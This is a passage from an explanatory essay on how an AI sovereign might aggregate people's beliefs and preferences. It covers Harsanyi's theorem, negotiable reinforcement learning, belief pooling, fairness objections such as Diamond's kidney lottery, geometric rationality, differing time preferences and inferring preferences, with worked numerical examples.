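The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice didn't already know how confident Bob was of green, learning it might make her less sure of red and the bet less attractive. Critch and Russell also have larger cases in mind, such as two countries that expect different things from a powerful AI. The countries might agree to share one on these terms, when they would otherwise race to build their own.

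### What happens to the loser

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell tested such an agent on a simulated frozen lake divided into squares. Its two principals wanted it to reach different goals. The first believed that its moves always succeeded, while the second believed that it had a 20% chance of slipping to the wrong square on each move.

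In a world without slipping, the agent first headed for the second principal's goal. After eight successful moves, it turned towards the first principal's goal. Those moves had multiplied the second principal's weight by 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, and left the first principal's unchanged. In a slippery world, the agent slipped on its first move. The first principal had given slipping a probability of zero, so their weight fell permanently to zero.

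Desai and colleagues also ran 100 simulations from each point along both routes to estimate what the losing principal would expect from the rest of the journey. In the world without slipping, the second principal remained hopeful until the agent turned round. In the slippery world, the first principal lost all hope after one move. Desai and colleagues worry that a losing party might be tempted to stop cooperating.

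In the published reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning*, one referee doubted that people would insist on a Pareto-optimal deal if a fairer one was available, or that they would reveal their beliefs precisely enough. Another referee thought the scheme would encourage honesty, because accurate predictions earn more weight.

The cake example shows that this isn't always true. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Bob is still 90% sure the cake is green, but Alice is only 60% sure it is red. If she reports her belief truthfully, a green cake leaves her with a weight of 0.4 and Bob with 0.9, so the robot gives it all to him. She gets all of a red cake, so her expected utility is 0.6 × 30 = 18. If she claims to be only 50% sure of red, she still gets all of a red cake, but a green one now leaves weights of 0.5 and 0.9, so the robot splits it. Her expected utility rises to 0.6 × 30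 + 0.4 × 20 = 26.

### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Another response to Mongin's result is to reject the requirement that the AI follow every unanimous preference. Gilboa and his co-authors imagine two gentlemen deciding whether to fight a duel to the death. Each gives winning a utility of 1, no duel 0 and losing −5. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so each expects a utility of at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from the duel, and both want to fight.

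The duelists agree to fight only because their beliefs contradict each other. If they had the same probabilities, whatever these were, their expected utilities from the duel would add up to −4, so at least one of them would refuse. Gilboa and his co-authors argue only that the agreement gives society no reason to approve of the duel, not that society must forbid it.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. In his example, the people of a small country all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some dislike their old way of life and expect the bridge to bring in enough goods and newcomers to end it. Others treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to bring a little extra trade and leave it intact. Mongin argues that the shared preference carries no weight for an observer who is supposed to rely on people's own reasons,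 because those reasons conflict.

Alice and Bob's agreement about the cake is spurious in the same way. Whatever the cake's colour, giving it to whoever predicted correctly produces a total utility of 30, while splitting it produces 40. An AI that gives Alice and Bob equal weight can therefore tell that their bet is wasteful without knowing who is right.

A defender of Alice and Bob's bet could reply with Mongin's distinction between the Pareto principle and the democratic idea that a decision is legitimate if the people themselves make it. If Alice and Bob sign a contract that settles their bet, the robot can point to their consent. An AI that merely predicts that its citizens would all favour some gamble can rely only on their preferences, so Mongin's objection applies in full.

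In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) distinguish disagreements about facts from disagreements about taste. If Ann swaps an apple for Bob's strawberry because their tastes differ, neither has made a mistake, because tastes can't be wrong. But if people trade because their beliefs conflict, at least one of them must be wrong. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler therefore count a unanimous preference for an option only if everyone could still prefer it while sharing the same probabilities. The duel fails this test because each man would need a chance of winning above 5/6, and they can't both have one. The cake bet fails too, because Alice prefers it to a split only if the probability of red is above 2/3, while Bob prefers it only if that probability is below 1/3.

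The philosophers Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse object that an AI can't simply set aside people's gambles and consider only the outcomes, because what counts as an outcome depends on how finely we describe it. For example, "the dam is built" leaves open whether the dam will hold, and "the dam holds" leaves open how it will affect the fish. Mongin and Pivato report the three philosophers' example of an observer who keeps switching between two options as the descriptions become more detailed. Designers who restrict the Pareto principle would therefore also have to choose how finely the AI describes outcomes.

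### Combining beliefs separately from tastes

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler narrow Harsanyi's condition. They require the AI to be indifferent between two options when everyone is, but only if the options depend solely on events to which everyone gives the same probability. If states can be divided finely enough, this condition holds exactly when the AI's utility function is a weighted sum of people's utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted sum of their probabilities. A person can have different weights in the two sums.

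The condition about agreed probabilities also determines what the AI should believe when people disagree. The proof begins with an event that everyone thinks is 50% likely. Everyone is indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't, so the AI must be indifferent too, which means it must also consider the event 50% likely. If states are finely divided, there are enough events of this kind that the AI's other probabilities must also be weighted sums of people's probabilities. In the duel, equal weights give each man a 50% chance of winning and an average utility of −2, so the AI prefers no duel. Florian Brandl obtained a similar result in 2021. In his version, according to *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024), the AI adds utilities on a scale from 0 to 1.

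Linear pooling can fail badly when people know different things. Imagine that a landslide has blocked one of three roads, and that an AI has to send an ambulance down one of them. At first everyone thinks there is a 49% chance that the north road is blocked, 2% for the middle road and 49% for the south. Ann then finds out that the south road is clear, and Bob finds out that the north road is clear:

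| | North blocked | Middle blocked | South blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's new beliefs | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Bob's new beliefs | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

Ann and Bob are now both 96% sure that the middle road is clear, and so is an AI that averages their beliefs. But if the north and south roads are clear, the landslide must be on the middle road. Mongin and Pivato use these numbers to show that even the restricted Pareto condition is too strong. Because Ann and Bob agree on the probability that the middle road is clear, the condition requires the AI to send the ambulance down that road, which is the wrong way.

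A further problem with linear pooling comes from Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, who studies what happens when everyone learns the same new fact. In his version of the duel, the first man has the same utilities as before. The second doesn't mind dying, so losing has a utility of 0 for him. The first man wins if he is stronger. The second wins if he is stronger or has a better weapon. With equal weights, the group's utility is 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does. The men then learn that nobody has a better weapon:

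| | First man stronger | Second man stronger | Second man has better weapon | Group's expected utility from duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man's beliefs | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | |
| Second man's beliefs | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.75 |
| Average first, then learn about the weapon | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Learn about the weapon first, then average | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0 | −0.19 |

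The group first plans to hold the duel if nobody turns out to have a better weapon. If it averages the men's beliefs again after they learn that nobody does, it abandons the plan, though nothing unexpected has happened. An AI that did this couldn't rely on its own plans.

Dietrich solves this problem by multiplying probabilities instead of adding them. For each state *s*, the AI's probability is proportional to

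*P*₁(*s*)^*b*₁ × *P*₂(*s*)^*b*₂ × … × *P*ₙ(*s*)^*b*ₙ,

where the weights *b*₁ to *b*ₙ add up to 1. This is called geometric pooling. Learning that one state is impossible leaves the ratios between the others unchanged, and geometric pooling depends only on such ratios, so it doesn't matter whether the AI learns or pools first. In the duel, both orders give a probability of 0.80 that the first man is stronger. Dietrich proves that, leaving aside cases with exactly two states, the AI has to combine utilities linearly and beliefs geometrically if it meets three conditions. It must revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule when everyone learns the same fact, follow unanimous preferences when everyone has the same beliefs about everything, and not jump abruptly when people's beliefs change slightly.

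Geometric pooling also gets the landslide right. Ann gives the south road no chance of being blocked and Bob gives the north road none, so only the middle road is left. But anyone with a positive weight can also make the AI treat a state as impossible by giving it zero probability. Geometric pooling still doesn't add up separate evidence. Suppose two doctors start out 50% sure that a patient has an infection, and independent tests make each of them 80% sure. Both kinds of pooling give 80%, but the two tests together justify about 94%. An AI that could see the test results should use them directly instead of averaging the doctors' conclusions.

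This suggests not pooling at all. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, notes that Harsanyi's formula applies again if the AI uses its own probabilities to work out what each person ought to prefer. He adds that when the AI knows more than the people it serves, the bargain that Desai and colleagues describe is worse for society. A sovereign might well know more than its citizens about landslides and dams. But if it is wrong, this method has no way to correct it, even when every citizen can see the mistake.

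The AI could also use more than one set of probabilities. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), society keeps a range of beliefs, each a weighted average of individual beliefs. Suppose a dam adds 100 to total utility if it holds and subtracts 900 if it bursts, so it is worth building only if the chance of bursting is below 10%. If people's estimates run from 2% to 5%, building is better under every belief in the range. If they run from 2% to 30%, building is better under some beliefs and worse under others, so the AI needs a further rule to decide.

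Researchers have recently studied how an AI with a range of beliefs should treat people who can't make up their minds. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, study a condition called Pareto\*. Under this condition, if some citizens think the dam is worse than leaving the valley alone and the rest can't decide, the AI must not judge the dam to be at least as good, because no citizen does. Their paper concerns people who are unsure of their own tastes. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) applies the idea to differing beliefs, but only where people have the same tastes about the outcomes at stake. This limit is meant to exclude agreements like the duel.

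### A ruler that keeps score

Changing the weights is most worrying when the AI rules for a long time. Suppose that each year the AI observes an event that Alice had thought 60% likely and Bob 50%. Alice's weight relative to Bob's grows by 20% a year. If they start out equal, she has about 6 times his weight after ten years, 38 times after twenty and more than 9,000 times after fifty. Bob's forecasts were only slightly worse than hers, but the AI now ignores him almost completely, even on questions unrelated to those forecasts. If the valley's residents had trusted a bad weather forecaster, they would have less say over whether the AI floods their homes, even though losing those homes would be just as bad for them.

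People can limit this risk by giving some probability to each other's views. If Bob gives even a 1% chance to Alice's whole view of the world being right, he must give every series of events at least 1% of the probability she gives it. Her weight relative to his can then grow at most a hundredfold. The first principal on the frozen lake lacked this protection because they were certain the agent would never slip. But a hundredfold loss is still large, and citizens who didn't know about the bet would have no reason to guard against it.

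The arrangement looks good to everyone in advance, because each side trusts its own beliefs and so expects its share of the weight to grow. This makes the theorem a useful guide for two governments that are negotiating over a shared AI, understand the terms and would otherwise build rival systems. Even then, Critch and Russell caution that the parties must be willing to keep to the contract after events show whose beliefs were right. The theorem is a much weaker basis for ruling a whole population. Most citizens never agreed to stake their influence on their beliefs, and children born later would start with less influence if their parents had forecast badly. Designers could set a minimum weight for each person, but the AI would then have to turn down some bargains that everyone wanted in advance.

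They could instead let the AI lose confidence in someone's forecasts without caring less about that person. For example, it could average Alice's and Bob's beliefs once, at the start, and then update the average by Bayes' rule. This avoids the inconsistency in Dietrich's duel, because the AI never averages again. After seeing a red cake, it would give Alice's beliefs nine times as much weight as Bob's. It would still split the cake, even though both would have preferred the bet.

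## Must the AI's own choices fit expected utility theory?

A hospital has one kidney to transplant, and Ann and Bob both need it. Their claims are equally strong, and the kidney would raise the utility of whoever gets it from 0 to 1. The AI sovereign that runs the hospital could give it to Ann because her name comes first in the alphabet, or it could toss a coin. Many people find the toss fairer, because it gives Bob a chance. But an AI that adds utilities is indifferent between the two options, because the total is 1 whoever gets the kidney.

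In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond used an example like this against Harsanyi's premise that society's own ranking must obey the expected utility axioms, in particular independence. Suppose the AI finds "Ann gets the kidney" and "Bob gets the kidney" equally good. Now replace each option with a 50% chance of that option and a 50% chance of "Ann gets the kidney". The first option is unchanged, while the second becomes a coin toss between Ann and Bob. By independence, the AI must find the coin toss exactly as good as giving Ann the kidney for certain. The Pareto principle doesn't settle the matter, because Ann would rather have the kidney for certain and Bob would rather have the toss.

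An indifferent AI may toss a coin, but it may not give up anything to do so. If Bob would gain 0.99 instead of 1, the AI has to give the kidney to Ann. It would decide every similar case the same way, so people who would gain slightly less than their rivals would never get a kidney.

Amartya Sen at first pointed out a gap in Diamond's example, though he later took it up himself. As Mongin and Pivato explain, the example is compelling only if we can compare how well off Ann and Bob are, whereas adding utilities requires only comparing their gains. If Bob would be better off without a kidney than Ann would be with one, fairness might favour giving it to her outright.

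### Harsanyi's replies

Harsanyi (1975) asked in the subtitle of *Nonlinear social welfare functions* whether welfare economists have "a Special Exemption from Bayesian Rationality". He thought they don't, and that anyone who chooses for society should meet the ordinary standards of rational choice. Sen answered that this takes for granted what those standards are. Cases like the kidney case are one way to test whether the axioms belong among those standards.

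Harsanyi also argued that a "great lottery of life" had already settled who would be Ann and who would be Bob. Each had the same chance in that lottery of becoming the person who gets the kidney, so a coin toss would add nothing. This reply assumes that uncertainty about who one is can be treated like any other risk, which *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer* rejects. Bob could also object that the lottery of life is imaginary, while the hospital could toss a real coin.

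### After the coin has landed

The economist Mark Machina illustrated the objection with a mother who has one present and two children, and would rather draw lots than simply give it to either child. Machina considers her preference rational, but expected utility theory can't account for it if outcomes are described only by which child gets the present.

Suppose a hospital's AI would rather toss a coin to decide who gets a kidney than simply give it to Ann. If Ann wins the toss, the AI can give her the kidney or toss again. If it acts on the same preference each time, it will go on tossing forever. To stop, it has to distinguish "Ann gets the kidney after winning a toss" from "Ann gets the kidney without a toss". The independence axiom rules out this distinction if both count as the same outcome. As Pitis describes the axiom, once one branch of a lottery has come up, what could have happened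 on the others no longer matters.

A defender of expected utility can include the distinction in the description of the outcomes. Suppose people resent losing without a fair toss, and this resentment lowers an outcome's score by 0.2. Giving Ann the kidney straight away then scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the toss scores 1, so the AI prefers the toss. After Ann has won, giving her the kidney scores 1. A second toss scores only 0.9, because Ann would have a 50% chance of losing a kidney she had already won and resenting it. The AI therefore tosses only once, and its choices obey all the axioms.

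This reply works well when people care how the AI decides. But if Bob doesn't care about the toss, the Pareto principle stops the AI from caring about it on his behalf, just as it rules out a liking for monuments that nobody shares. Someone who thinks the AI owes Bob a chance regardless of his feelings will find this inadequate. The reply also needs a limit on what the description of an outcome can include. If it can include any detail of the AI's past, no series of choices could violate independence.

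### A formula that favours the toss

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, build the preference for tossing into society's ranking. They keep strong Pareto, continuity and expected utility for individuals, but replace independence for society with two other conditions:

- Mixture symmetry: if two options are equally good, a lottery that gives them chances of 1/3 and 2/3 is as good as one with the chances reversed. The same goes for any other pair of chances.
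- Randomisation preference: if two options are equally good for society but some people prefer one and some prefer the other, a coin toss between them is better than either.

They prove that the AI's formula must then be quadratic. It can contain people's expected utilities, the squares of these and the products of pairs of them, but nothing more complicated. A simple example is

*U*_A + *U*_B + *U*_A × *U*_B.

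Giving the kidney to either person scores 1, while the toss scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25. The quadratic shape comes from mixture symmetry, which requires the AI's score to follow a curve that looks the same from both ends as Ann's chance of the kidney rises from 0% to 100%. A parabola with ends of equal height meets this requirement and peaks at 50%.

Epstein and Segal defend mixture symmetry by arguing that if the AI finds the two options equally good, it has already judged that Ann's and Bob's claims balance. Preferring a lottery that favours Ann to one that favours Bob just as strongly would contradict that judgement. They admit that a similar condition for three equally good options would make randomising worthless again, but reply that a third option destroys the symmetry between the other two.

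The formula also leads the AI to hold draws when one patient would gain more than the other. If Bob would gain only 0.9, the AI gives Ann a 56% chance of the kidney and Bob a 44% chance. Over a thousand such pairs of patients, this loses about 44 units of utility compared with always giving the kidney to the person who would gain more. Epstein and Segal acknowledge Harsanyi's argument that giving moral value to artificial randomisation leads to very counterintuitive policies. A supporter of the draws would say that, in return for this loss, people like Bob get a real chance of a kidney, when they would otherwise have none.

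Epstein and Segal give up the independence axiom and also a weaker one, statewise dominance. This is the seemingly obvious principle that two options are equally good if they turn out equally well whichever way a coin lands. It bears on the choice between giving Ann a kidney outright and tossing a coin to decide whether she or Bob gets it. If the coin lands heads, Ann gets the kidney under either option. If it lands tails, the toss gives it to Bob, which is just as good as giving it to Ann. So anyone who prefers the toss must reject statewise dominance or deny that the two results are equally good. Peitler and Schlag mention another way to drop expected utility for society, which leads to relative egalitarianism. This approach puts everyone on a 0–1 scale and favours whoever is worst off on that scale.

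### Fair chances or fair outcomes?

Many egalitarians care less about people's chances than about how they end up. The legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico illustrate the difference with an example. One policy gives Ann 3 and Bob 1 for certain. Another tosses a coin and gives the winner 4 and the loser 0. The coin toss equalises their prospects, because each gets 2 on average, but it widens the gap between them from 2 to 4, whoever wins. Ex ante egalitarians, who judge people's prospects before the coin lands, favour the toss, while ex post egalitarians, who judge the final distribution, favour the certain policy. Adler and Sanchirico take the ex post view and advise policymakers to focus on how equitable the outcome is likely to be, rather than on how equitable people's prospects are.

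The choice affects what a government spends on safety. According to Adler and Sanchirico, a government that takes the ex post view will typically spend more on preventing events such as pandemics, terrorist attacks and natural disasters. Everyone faces a small risk from these events, but when one happens, it leaves a few people very badly off.

An ex post egalitarian can keep expected utility for the AI and give up the ex ante Pareto principle. The AI that adds square roots of utilities does this, but it overrides people's preferences even when everyone is certain to end up equal. Suppose a coin decides whether everyone gets 1 or everyone gets 0. Each person expects 0.5, but the AI would rather give everyone 0.3 for certain.

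The economist Marc Fleurbaey's rule, as Mongin and Pivato describe it, avoids this. For each possible result, the AI finds the utility level that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. For example, if results are judged by the sum of the square roots of people's utilities, giving one person 1 and another 0 is as good as giving each 0.25, because √0.25 + √0.25 = √1 + √0. The AI then maximises the expected value of this level. Its ranking follows the preferences everyone shares when there is no risk, and when everyone is sure to end up with the same utility as each other.

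Mongin and Pivato also describe a compromise by Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, which takes several weighted averages and uses the lowest. In their example there are four, each of which gives one person 70% of the weight, spread slightly unevenly between heads and tails. The rules rank four prospects differently:

| Prospect | Sum | Quadratic example | Fleurbaey's rule | Lowest average |
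|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets 1, Bob gets 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Coin toss: winner gets 1, loser gets 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Both get 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin toss: both get 1 or both get 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Premise of Harsanyi's that the rule gives up | None | Independence | Pareto | Both |

Only the compromise ranks both the toss above favouring Ann and equal results above the toss. However, it also ranks the toss above giving the kidney to either person, which violates independence. And it ranks a certain 0.45 for each person above the toss, although both people expect 0.5 from the toss and so prefer it. Fleurbaey likewise criticises compromises that average ex ante and ex post rules, on the grounds that they may inherit the faults of both.

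His own rule doesn't answer Diamond's objection, since it treats the toss as no better than giving the kidney to Ann. It also overrides unanimous preferences. If the alternative to the toss is 0.3 each for certain, Ann and Bob both prefer the toss, but an AI following the rule chooses 0.3 each. One argument for this choice is that the AI would also make it if it knew how the coin would land, because either result would leave one person with nothing. It seems strange for it to choose differently only because it doesn't know which person that will be.

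Ann and Bob can reply that they don't know either, and that they are the ones taking the risk. In the duel, two people agreed only because their beliefs conflicted, so an AI could discount their agreement. Here Ann and Bob have the same correct probabilities and want the better gamble. An ex post egalitarian AI therefore has to override people who have made no mistake, which is a serious drawback. How often it must do this depends on how strongly its formula favours equality.

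### A sum without assuming expected utility

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2016), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, show that giving up expected utility need not lead to either kind of egalitarianism. They start from a single ranking of individual prospects, which also says whether Ann's prospect is better than Bob's. Three conditions then determine the AI's ranking for a fixed population:

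1. If every person faces the same prospect under two options, the options are equally good.
2. If everyone faces the same prospect and is certain to share the same fate, the AI ranks options as the individual ranking does.
3. If a lottery leads to further options, swapping people's places within one of those options makes no difference.

Under the third condition, giving Ann the kidney is as good as tossing a coin between her and Bob. The toss gives each of them a 50% chance of a utility of 1 and a 50% chance of 0. The first condition makes this as good as a toss that gives both of them 1 or both of them 0. Under the second condition, the AI judges that toss as an individual would judge a 50% chance of 1. The same steps work for any option, so the AI ranks societies as if it had an equal chance of being each member.

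If the individual ranking obeys the expected utility axioms, the result is Harsanyi's sum with equal weights. McCarthy and colleagues don't have to assume that the AI obeys the axioms, because its obedience follows from the individual ranking. If that ranking breaks the axioms, the AI's will reflect it. Suppose individuals are so cautious that they value an even chance of a low and a high utility at

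(3 × low + high) / 4.

The AI then values a society of two people by the same formula. It would rather give both people 0.3 than give one of them 1 and the other 0, because the unequal outcome scores only 0.25. This preference looks egalitarian, but the AI is still indifferent between giving Ann the kidney and tossing a coin for it. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that many apparently egalitarian judgements may express attitudes to individual risk that violate independence.

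The result weakens the objection that Harsanyi's sum depends on holding governments to the standards of individual rationality. But Diamond would reject the third condition, which includes the indifference he finds unfair. The conditions also require a ranking that compares different people's prospects, so they don't solve the problem of finding a common scale.

### Multiplying instead of adding

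In a proposal that AI safety writers call geometric rationality, the AI maximises the geometric average of people's expected utilities, which for two people is the square root of *U*_A × *U*_B. This leads to the same choices as Nash's bargaining rule with each person's zero as the fallback, so it needs no common unit of utility. Supporters like this because nobody has a convincing way to compare people's units.

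They also argue that the rule reconciles utilitarians with egalitarians. In the earlier example, Ann's plan is worth 1 to her and 0 to Bob, Bob's plan is worth 0 to Ann and 1 to him, and the compromise is worth 0.8 to Ann and 0.6 to Bob. The compromise has the highest product. If we divide Ann's utilities by 0.8 and Bob's by 0.6, the compromise is worth 1 to each of them and has both the highest sum and the highest minimum, so utilitarians and egalitarians would both choose it. But the scale is derived from the choice itself, so it isn't independent evidence that the choice was right.

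The rule pays with independence. Suppose a town can build a library or a stadium. There is also an 80% chance that money will arrive for a railway, which would replace either of them and would be worth exactly as much as the stadium to both people:

| Plan | Ann | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Stadium | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Railway if the money arrives, otherwise library | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
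| Railway if the money arrives, otherwise stadium | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |

If the railway had never been possible, the AI would build the stadium. When the railway is possible, the AI plans to build the library if the money doesn't arrive. But it would then face the original choice again, and an AI that recalculated would switch to the stadium, and might even pay to do so. Supporters say that it should keep to its plan because the plan was fair to both people. Bob could fairly object that a railway he never got shouldn't count against him.

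Ignoring units has another cost, which shows up when Ann and Bob would gain different amounts from the kidney. If each person's zero is life without it, the rules give Ann these chances:

| Bob's gain, if Ann's is 1 | Sum | Quadratic example | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 56% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Under the geometric rule, the AI tosses a fair coin even if the kidney would give Ann thirty healthy years and Bob a few weeks. That may be the best an AI can do if we can't compare their gains, but if we can compare them even roughly, the rule discards the information that matters most.

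### What people choose as a compromise

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people's judgements fit the product or the sum of the groups' benefits. They asked US adults to imagine that the local health department wanted advice on three proposals affecting three equally large groups, and to pick the best compromise. Depending on the scenario, the proposals would save money on medical visits, shorten waits or journeys, or lengthen lives. In one scenario, a proposal saved each group $51 per visit, while another saved two groups $101 and the third only $1. The unequal proposal has the higher sum, 203 against 153, but the equal one has a much higher product. A third proposal was worse on both counts.

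To help with the numbers, some participants saw a chart in which area represented the sum, some saw one in which volume represented the product, and some saw both. In the main set of scenarios, each version of the test had 102 participants and produced 216 answers to cases where the rules disagree:

| Charts | Chose the product's favourite | Chose the sum's favourite | Chose neither | Chose the joint favourite when the rules agreed |
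|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% | 42% |
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 15% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% | 76% |

Participants chose the product's proposal far more often than the sum's, even with the chart designed to make the sum visible. Without charts, only 42% chose the proposal that both rules favoured, compared with the 33% expected from guessing, so many participants probably struggled with the bare numbers. Participants also preferred the product's proposal when a rule that helps only the worst-off group favoured a different one. This fits earlier experiments, cited by Moore and colleagues, in which people chose the highest total over the best outcome for the worst off.

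The experiment is weaker evidence against Harsanyi than these figures suggest. It measured outcomes in dollars, minutes, days and years, whereas Harsanyi added utilities. If each further dollar does less good than the one before, a utilitarian may also choose $51 for everyone. Moore and colleagues note that multiplying amounts gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms. The proposals also contained no lotteries, so the experiment didn't test whether people reject independence. An AI that maximised the expected sum of the logarithms of the amounts each group received would agree with most participants and still obey the expected utility axioms.

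The results matter more for designers who add up raw scores without asking what they measure. Moore and colleagues applied both rules to Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that lists values for and against an action and weighs them by a sum. The rules disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, or about 1.5%. The researchers also gave the main test to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. It too favoured the product when the rules disagreed, but in the main set of scenarios it often failed to choose the option both rules favoured when they agreed.

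### Options the AI cannot rank

The AI might also give up the completeness axiom. Suppose Ann can't decide whether a tram line would be better than a bus line. The tram is better by 0.4 on one of her two utility functions and worse by 0.2 on the other. Bob is sure that the tram is better by 0.1. With equal weights, the tram is better overall by 0.5 or worse by 0.1, depending on which of Ann's functions the AI uses.

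Danan, Gajdos and Tallon's extension of Harsanyi's theorem requires each of the AI's utility functions to be a weighted sum of some combination of people's functions, but it doesn't require the AI to use every combination. An AI could therefore keep only the combination in which the tram scores lower than the bus, and choose the bus, although neither Ann nor Bob prefers it.

Kurata and Nakamura's condition Pareto\* forbids this, because it stops the AI from judging the bus at least as good when no citizen does. They prove that an AI satisfies the condition exactly when, for every combination of people's functions, one of the AI's functions is a weighted sum of the functions in that combination. The proof assumes that all the functions agree on how to rank at least one pair of outcomes. If everyone is torn between the same functions, Pareto and Pareto\* together require the AI to be torn between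 exactly those functions.

The AI then represents people's doubts faithfully, but it may be able to rank very few options. A thousand citizens who each waver between two functions could produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. In the tram example, an AI that uses both combinations with equal weights leaves the tram and the bus unranked, even though it still has to build something.

Choosing arbitrarily between unranked options can lead the AI to a worse outcome. Suppose heated stops would make the tram better by 0.02 for both people. The heated tram and the bus are also unranked, so the AI might drop its plan for the heated tram in favour of the bus, and later drop the bus for a plain tram. Each step looks permissible, but both people would have preferred the heated tram. To avoid such a sequence, the AI has to remember which options it has already turned down.

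Giving up completeness doesn't help Diamond, because each of the AI's utility functions still obeys independence. If one function gives Ann twice Bob's weight and another does the reverse, giving Ann the kidney scores 2 on the first and 1 on the second, while the coin toss scores 1.5 on both. The AI can't rank the toss above giving Ann the kidney, because the first function scores the toss lower.

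### Patient and impatient citizens

Remembering the past also solves a problem about time. Pitis imagines an agent that serves two objectives, which could equally be two citizens. One values play, which is worth 0.5 a day, but cares only half as much about each day as about the day before. The other values work, which is worth 0.3 a day, and cares 90% as much about each day as about the day before. Adding their values gives these totals:

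| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to start working tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same table, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that an AI cannot meet five conditions at once if the people it serves discount the future at different rates. The conditions are that it obeys the expected utility axioms, satisfies Pareto indifference, gives everyone some weight, never comes to regret a plan without learning something new, and ranks future plans without regard to the past. Together they require the AI to discount the future at the same rate as each person.

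The solution is to multiply each person's weight by their own discount factor as time passes. After one day, the weight on play falls to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9. Working from then on scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing for one more day first scores 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. Its rewards now depend on history, but it needs to store only one extra number for each citizen. This AI gives up none of Harsanyi's premises, because its weights on people's whole futures, as evaluated on the first day, are still fixed.

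The drawback is that impatient people lose influence over time. If one citizen discounts the future by 5% a year and another by 1%, the first has about an eighth of the second's weight after fifty years, even if the first has come to care about the future just as much. Pitis objects that a later generation shouldn't have to carry out its ancestors' preferences. His remedy, historical discounting, mixes the inherited weights at every step with new ones based on people's current preferences.

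He tests this on an agent that at first prefers to play constantly but, over ten steps, comes to prefer playing once every ten steps. If the agent uses only the inherited weights, the plan is worth 3.20 to the first decision-maker, but the agent never plays again after the first step. With 90% inherited and 10% fresh weights, the plan is still worth 3.11 to the first decision-maker, and the agent eventually plays as often as it later prefers. An AI that governed for generations could accept that small loss, but it would sometimes have to depart from its earlier plans.

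## Whose preferences count, and which of them?

Harsanyi's theorem starts from one utility function for each person. An AI sovereign can't simply infer these from people's choices, because those choices often violate the expected utility axioms. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists some well-documented violations: people choose differently when the same options are worded differently, weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and misjudge very small and very large probabilities. The AI therefore has to construct a consistent version of each person's preferences before it can add them up.

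### From choices to utility functions

AI researchers usually assume, as in the Bradley–Terry model, that people try to get what they prefer and sometimes slip at random. But random slips can't explain errors that always go in the same direction. Suppose Dora faces a 1% chance of a flood each year and would pay at most £20 a year for full insurance. If we count each pound as one unit of utility, at least two explanations fit:

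| Explanation | Harm the flood would do her | Value to her of removing the risk |
|---|---|---|
| She judges the risk correctly | 2,000 | 20 |
| She treats a 1% risk as if it were 4% | 500 | 5 |

The AI should build a flood barrier that would cost Dora £10 a year if the first explanation is correct, but not if the second is. Watching how she responds to other risks could show whether she inflates small probabilities, but not whether the AI should correct this as a mistake or respect it as a fear.

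*Beyond Preferences* also cites a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. A person's behaviour fits both the theory that they are pursuing what they want and the absurd theory that they are trying to get as little of it as possible. Favouring simpler theories doesn't rule out the absurd one. The AI's designers therefore have to supply assumptions about how people make mistakes.

Sometimes people have no settled preference for an AI to find. *Beyond Preferences* argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. Dora's neighbour Emil may never have thought about how much money would make up for leaving the valley. If the AI asks him, his answer may depend on whether it first mentions his grandparents' graves or a new flat near the hospital. In that case, the AI would have helped create the preference it was trying to measure.

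### What people would want if they knew more

Harsanyi thought that welfare economics and ethics should use people's informed preferences, the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts and made full use of them, rather than their actual preferences. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), he imagines Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly thinks it works better than A. Ron's informed preference is for A. Yudkowsky gives a similar example, in which Fred wants a diamond but asks for the wrong box, and his friend hands him the one that contains it.

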